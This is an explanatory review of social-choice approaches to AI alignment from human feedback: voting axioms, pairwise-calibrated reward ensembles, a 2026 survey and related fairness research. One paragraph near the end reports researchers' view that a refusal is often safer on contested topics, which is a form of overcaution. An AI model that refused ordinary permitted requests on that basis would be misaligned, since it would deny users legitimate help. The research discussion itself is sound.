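*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* is on a 2026 reading list at the University of Pennsylvania. Large reward models can represent far more than a weighted sum of fixed features, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that more flexible models can also violate the axioms. Their paper, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, was presented at the machine learning conference ICLR and revised that November. It shows that PO and PMC can both fail when the reward function is a polynomial of any fixed degree. PO can also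 fail for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on its parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy expect the same of deeper networks and transformers, but have not proved it.

In Hollender and Kraiczy's polynomial example, two thirds of the voters want as much as possible of one feature, and the rest want as much as possible of another. The responses that the majority likes best have slightly more of the first feature and much less of the second. A reward function that falls as either feature rises therefore fits the votes perfectly, and the responses are placed so that no other polynomial of the same degree fits as well. Hollender and Kraiczy then add a response with slightly more of both features than an existing one. Every voter prefers the new response, but it gets a lower reward. The example needs 8 carefully placed responses for polynomials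 of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Larger models can therefore still fail this way, but the known counterexamples become more elaborate as the model grows.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) found that more detailed features help a reward model tell responses apart but also expose more majority cycles, which no single reward function can fit. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

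Changing the training data is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that linear rewards satisfy PO if the comparisons point evenly in all directions of the feature space and the two responses are the same distance apart in every comparison. The guarantee also covers responses that nobody has compared. With such data, if the weights contradicted a unanimous preference, turning them towards the direction that everyone favours would reduce every voter's loss. An even spread of directions alone is not enough, as they show with a counterexample whose proof they completed using GPT-6. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling. Covering all directions evenly is harder, and may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy have not yet worked out how many comparisons this would take.

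PMC fails even with such data, but Micha and her coauthors question whether it is desirable in that case. If two groups want different things, PMC makes the result jump from one group's preference to the other's once the other group exceeds 50%. In many applications, people might prefer something in between.

Hollender and Kraiczy also argue that PO matters more when the voters are written principles than when they are people. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles to guide the comparisons between responses, and each principle can be treated as a voter. Halpern and colleagues accept that a large crowd of annotators will rarely agree unanimously, but they defend PO as a minimum standard because a rule that violates it ignores even unanimous agreement. Three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can easily agree, and violating PO would then mean rewarding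 a response that is worse in every respect the developer wrote down. PMC looks less attractive in this setting because it could let helpfulness and honesty outvote harmlessness.

### The cost of enforcing the axioms

If real people's rankings don't come from linear functions, there may be no weights that respect all their unanimous preferences, in which case leximax Copeland returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by adding a separate correction to each response's reward, keeping the total correction as small as possible while satisfying both axioms. The size of that total measures how far the votes are from what a linear function can express. The corrections can't be used to score new responses, so a second method also penalises the weights for each comparison they would get wrong without the corrections.

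Nasipuri and colleagues tested both methods on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 groups at a time and described each statement by 768 features. The smallest corrections that satisfied the axioms totaled about 0.002, a tenth of the 0.02 that would suffice without a linear function. The table compares BTL with the second method's weights, without the corrections.

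| Pairs in the wrong order | BTL with linear rewards | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All of these | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The total fell by 16.12 percentage points. BTL's 2.24% is also evidence that the failure Ge and colleagues proved possible can occur with real votes, although it was rare here and unanimity meant agreement among only five people. The comparison favours the new method, which directly penalises the mistakes counted in the table, while BTL tries to match the share of people who prefer each response. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted mistakes on the same rankings they used to fit the weights. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a close fit is little evidence of how well the rewards would rank new responses.

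## USC since 2024: representing disagreement with several reward functions

Micha became an assistant professor of computer science at USC in August 2024, according to USC's Viterbi School of Engineering. She belongs to its Theory Group and its Center for AI in Society. Her website lists two research threads. One is combining preferences into collective decisions, from citizens' assemblies to RLHF, and the other is fairness in AI systems.

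That autumn she taught a course with the same title as her thesis. Her course description lists "human alignment" as an application of voting, alongside participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In 2025 she presented Ge and colleagues' results on axioms at the AI conference AAAI, and the proceedings include an abstract under her name alone. According to the timetable in USC's *CSCI 699* (2025), she gave a guest lecture, *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, in Erdem Bıyık's course on robot learning on 26 September 2025. Pluralistic alignment means training AI systems to reflect differing human values instead of a single standard.

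### One reward function or two

The first half of the lecture covered the axioms. Even a rule that satisfies them, such as leximax Copeland, returns one ranking for everybody. Micha introduced the second half with an example of three people who all rank response C last. Two of them prefer A to B, and the third prefers B to A.

A single reward function has to rank either A or B first. If it ranks A first, it represents everyone as preferring A. Only two thirds do, so the error is 1/3 and the squared error is 1/9. Two reward functions, one ranking A first with weight 2/3 and the other ranking B first with weight 1/3, match the actual split, so the error is zero.

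Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call this property pairwise calibration. Micha and Itai Shapira are the other two authors, and the paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. A set of weighted reward functions is an ensemble. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $p^*$ be the share of people who prefer $y_1$, and let $\hat p$ be the total weight of the reward functions that do:

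$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big].$$

The calibration error is the average of $(\hat p-p^*)^2$ over prompts and over pairs of responses that the original language model might give. An error of 0.01 means the ensemble's shares are typically off by about 10 percentage points.

A single BTL reward function can predict the two-thirds share correctly, but the last step of RLHF can still turn a modest gap in reward into a model that almost always gives A. Halpern and colleagues consider only which response each function ranks higher, partly because that order largely determines what the trained model does and partly because this definition is easier to work with.

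The method requires no record of who made which judgement and doesn't sort people into groups. To build several reward functions, researchers usually cluster annotators by demographics or past choices and train one function per cluster. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that the same person's preferences change with the context.

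### How large an ensemble has to be

An ensemble with one reward function per annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody can observe those functions and there would be far too many of them. For a single prompt, a classical theorem in geometry guarantees a perfectly calibrated ensemble with at most one more function than there are pairs of responses. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so 46 functions are enough.

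Halpern and colleagues proved that finding perfect ensembles is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exact knowledge of every share. Some tables of shares can't come from any population of people with consistent preferences. For instance, if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, nobody can prefer C to A. A fast algorithm for finding perfect ensembles could also recognise these impossible tables, which would solve the famous NP-hard problem of deleting as few arrows as possible from a network so that no loops remain.

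An approximate ensemble can be much smaller. Halpern and colleagues proved that an error of $\varepsilon$ takes only about $1/\varepsilon$ reward functions. The reason is the same as for opinion polls. Pick $k$ people at random and give their reward functions equal weight. On a pair where a share $p$ of the population prefers the first response, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}.$$

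Some choice of $k$ people must do at least as well as the average choice, so an ensemble of 25 functions with an error of 0.01 or less always exists, no matter how many people or responses there are. Such an ensemble works rather like a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery, with reward functions in place of members.

A well-calibrated ensemble might include a few reward functions that nearly everybody would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues score each function by how often it disagrees with a random person about a random pair. They call a function an outlier if its score exceeds $\beta$ times the best achievable score plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt\varepsilon$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in RLHF.) For any $\beta$ of at least 2, outliers have at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the total weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most $\big(\sqrt\varepsilon+\tfrac1{\beta-1}\big)^2$.

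Suppose an ensemble is typically off by 1 point, and the best single function disagrees with people 5% of the time. With $\beta=11$, a function is an outlier if it disagrees with people more than 67% of the time. Removing all the outliers raises the typical error to at most 11 points.

This guarantee weakens when people are more divided. If the best function disagrees with people 25% of the time, the same $\beta$ puts the threshold far above 100%, so nothing counts as an outlier. Lowering $\beta$ to 3 brings the threshold down to 79%, but the typical error could then rise to 51 points, whereas siding with the majority on every pair would never be off by more than 50. The theorem therefore protects best against extreme reward functions when people mostly agree, which is when developers least need an ensemble.

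The fourth theorem shows that an ensemble's error on a large enough sample of comparisons is close to its error on the whole population, apart from a constant that comes from having few annotators per comparison. The sample size needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of reward functions times the complexity of each one. As with many results of this kind, the constants are large. For eight linear reward functions with 768 features, the bound requires over a billion comparisons to guarantee an error within 0.1 of the true one, while the largest dataset in the experiments has 263,256. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works on datasets of realistic size.

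### Fitting each model to what is left over

Choosing all the reward functions and weights at once would take too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time. They train the first on the shares of annotators who preferred each response. Next, they calculate the remaining error on every comparison, train a second reward model to predict that error, and readjust the weights to minimize the total error. They repeat this until new models stop helping.

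In the example with three people, the first model ranks A above B, so it predicts a share of 1 when the true share is 2/3, leaving an error of −1/3. The second model's output can't go below zero, so it gets closest to that error by ranking B firmly above A. Reweighting then gives the two models weights of 2/3 and 1/3. On real data, each new model concentrates on the comparisons that the earlier ones got most wrong.

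This requires data on minority votes, which many developers discard by reducing the votes on each comparison to a single majority label before training. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues show that when each response can have any reward, training on majority labels also makes BTL follow the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count.

### The experiments

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models on each of four public datasets. They built the models on Llama-3-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024.

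| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of the judgements | Judgements per comparison | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Scores from AI models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% |

They compared the ensembles with the best possible single reward function that makes an all-or-nothing choice on each pair. This function always picks the majority's choice, so on MultiPref it is off by 37 points on average. On all four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat it on prompts not used in training. The gains levelled off at around six models.

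This test is hard because the ideal function uses people's actual votes on the new prompts, which no real reward model has, and because no reward function could match every majority if the majorities form a cycle. It is also easy in one respect, since it ignores the vote shares that a BTL model predicts from the gaps between rewards, and those predictions could well be closer to the truth than an all-or-nothing choice. The result establishes that several rankings represent a divided group better than one ranking does, but not that an ensemble predicts votes better than an ordinary reward model.

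Having few annotators per pair also inflates the measured error. If a population is evenly split and four annotators judge the pair, the share of the four who prefer one option is typically off by 25 percentage points, so even a perfect ensemble would show an error of about 0.06. Halpern and colleagues proved that this noise adds the same amount, on average, to every ensemble's measured error, so minimising that error is still sensible.

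Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the models in an ensemble differ. For each of 50 new prompts, they generated 100 varied responses with the original language model, had every reward model rank them, and compared the rankings. The rankings differed substantially, though least on Reddit TL;DR, which is the smallest dataset and consists only of summaries. Picking the top-ranked response from a large sample is a common substitute for training a language model on a reward. They propose using the ensemble to fine-tune a separate language model on each reward, but they did not do this. Two reward models can also rank responses differently either because they reflect different views or because both are inaccurate, and comparing their rankings doesn't show which.

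No later work appears to have tested pairwise calibration directly, but a related result from 2026 also supports using several reward models. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* studies image models repeatedly retrained on their own best outputs. After 25 rounds of choosing outputs with a single reward model, the score for image quality and variety (lower is better) had worsened to between 60 and 72. It was 52 to 58 with two reward models taking turns, and about 44 with three. The three reward models were existing ones with equal weights, so the experiment did not test matching them to people's votes.

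### What pairwise shares leave out

Different populations can produce identical shares. Here half the people rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, but the ensemble consists of two quite different rankings:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| People | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Ensemble | B, A, C | C, A, B |

The people and the ensemble both split evenly on every pair, so the calibration is perfect. But a system that followed this ensemble would give B, which is nobody's favourite, half the time and C the other half. It would never give A, the favourite of half the people.

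Halpern and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say they are looking for any calibrated ensemble, since nobody can reconstruct the real groups from this kind of data. They add that matching people's favourites among three or more responses would need richer questions, such as asking people to rank several responses or pick the best one.

Recording who gave each answer would also help. In the table, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but none of the ensemble's rankings combine those two preferences, so two answers from the same person are enough to reveal the mismatch. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, another proposal from 2026, uses such records to learn a few basic reward functions and a separate mixture of them for each identified annotator. These personal reward models then become potential members of a jury. The method keeps information that pairwise calibration discards,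 but it only works if developers collect enough judgements from each person and keep track of whose they are.

Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a calibrated ensemble once each reward function has its own language model. The system can show answers from all the models (or merge them into one statement), choose the model that best fits a preference the user has stated, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

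Suppose again that two thirds of users prefer A and one third prefer B, and that the system can't tell which kind of user is asking. If it always gives A, 67% of users get the answer they prefer. If it picks at random in proportion to the weights, the share falls to $(2/3)^2+(1/3)^2$, or 56%. Random choice keeps answers varied over many requests, which Halpern and colleagues consider especially valuable for creative work such as stories. For someone who wants one good answer to one question, random choice seems worse than following the majority, and the ensemble is more useful for showing both answers or letting the user choose.

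Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested or sensitive subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views. They add that refusing too often makes a system less useful, and that answers which look neutral can contain hidden bias. They prefer small ensembles to a model for every user because extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers.

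### The 2026 survey

Pairwise calibration is one of several options in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, which appeared in *ACM SIGecom Exchanges* in June 2026. Micha wrote it with Halpern (by then at Google Research) and Procaccia, Shapira, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang at Harvard. They disclose that AI models helped with the ideas and the writing. Nasipuri and colleagues have adopted the paper's definition of alignment.

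According to the survey, alignment involves choosing fair principles for dealing with people who hold different values, as well as getting AI to follow human values at all. Halpern and colleagues treat training as a series of choices about which questions to ask people, how to combine the answers, and how strongly to optimise for the result. Micha appears to have made no public statement on AI risk, timelines or regulation, so this is the fullest account of her views on AI.

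One flaw the survey discusses is that adding a near-copy of one response can change how BTL ranks the others. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. Against a third response, C, A wins 65% of the time and B wins 80%. A's average win rate is 62.5% and B's is 60%, so BTL, which follows the Borda count here, puts A first. Now add a paraphrase of C that gets the same results as C against A and B. A's average becomes 63.3% and B's becomes 66.7%, so B moves ahead even though nobody's preferences have changed. Language models often produce paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues proved that giving less weight to responses in crowded regions solves the problem, provided the developer can say what makes two responses similar.

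Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. The survey gives an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are the same, but Nash welfare, the product that Micha used in her doctoral work on bandits, favours the first response. One comparison per person can't identify the favoured response, because the vote may be a tie whichever one it is. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to optimise for any such measure of welfare.

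The survey also covers Nash learning from human feedback, a method that uses no rewards. It looks for a model whose responses people would prefer to those of any other model at least half the time on average. When majorities form a symmetric cycle among three responses, the model gives each one a third of the time. If one response beats all the others, the model always gives that one, unless a penalty keeps it near the original model.

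The survey reports results by Gölz and colleagues, who compared the methods by how much total benefit people could lose in the worst case. They assume that people choose as in the BTL model, where a larger $\eta$ means that people more reliably pick the response they prefer. For large $\eta$, the best possible total can be at least $\eta$ times the total from RLHF without its penalty. For Nash learning, the worst-case factor is about $\eta/2$, which is the best any method can guarantee from a single comparison per person.

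Nash learning has a different aim from pairwise calibration, so this doesn't necessarily make it the better choice. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, Nash learning always gives A, as a single reward function would under strong optimisation, but a calibrated ensemble keeps a model that would give B. The survey doesn't recommend one over the other, and no theorem could settle the choice, because it depends on whether the developer wants to maximise total benefit or ensure that minorities get something.

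### Fair division from complaints, and other recent work

Micha has continued to work on fairness outside AI alignment. *USC Research Advances Fairer Algorithms and Smarter Markets at EC 2026* (Tang, 2026) lists two of her papers at the July 2026 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in Rome.

*Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (Liu, Kempe and Micha, 2026) studies how to divide items fairly when nobody has said what they want. Suppose several research groups share a laboratory. Listing their preferences over every combination of time slots would be impractical, but at the end of each week a group can complain that another group got a better deal. The aim is an allocation in which any group that envies another would stop if the other group lost one slot.

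Giving the unhappy group one of the envied group's slots can eventually lead back to an earlier allocation, so the algorithm instead keeps track of all the preferences consistent with the complaints so far. It picks one set of these preferences and proposes an allocation that would be fair if that guess were right. Each new complaint rules out a large part of the remaining possibilities. Liu and colleagues proved that if a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, the number of rounds needed to find a fair allocation grows only polynomially with the numbers of people and items. This holds even if the algorithm receives just one complaint per round and always the least helpful one. If it is told only that someone has a complaint, and not who envies whom, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of people.

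The process may also stop at an unfair allocation if nobody complains. Liu and colleagues consider that acceptable, since an allocation that bothers no one may be good enough in practice. Stopping there is harder to accept if some groups are slower to complain than others.

The other paper, with Satish Panda and Vasilis Varsamis, is *Dynamic Consistent Proportionally Fair Clustering*. Its title combines a subject of Micha's doctoral work, placing facilities fairly, with the problem of data that change over time. Buchbinder, Levin and Yang (2025) describe the standard version of that problem in *Competitively Consistent Clustering*. Points are added and removed, and an algorithm has to keep a good set of centres while opening and closing as few as possible. A town whose population shifts would face the same difficulty in placing its parks, because it can't move them every year.

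Micha's work on sortition has taken a similar direction. In *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci and Micha (2026) designed lotteries for permanent assemblies in which one panel replaces another. The lotteries give everyone an equal chance of serving and keep the combined membership of all panels so far approximately proportional to the population at every stage.
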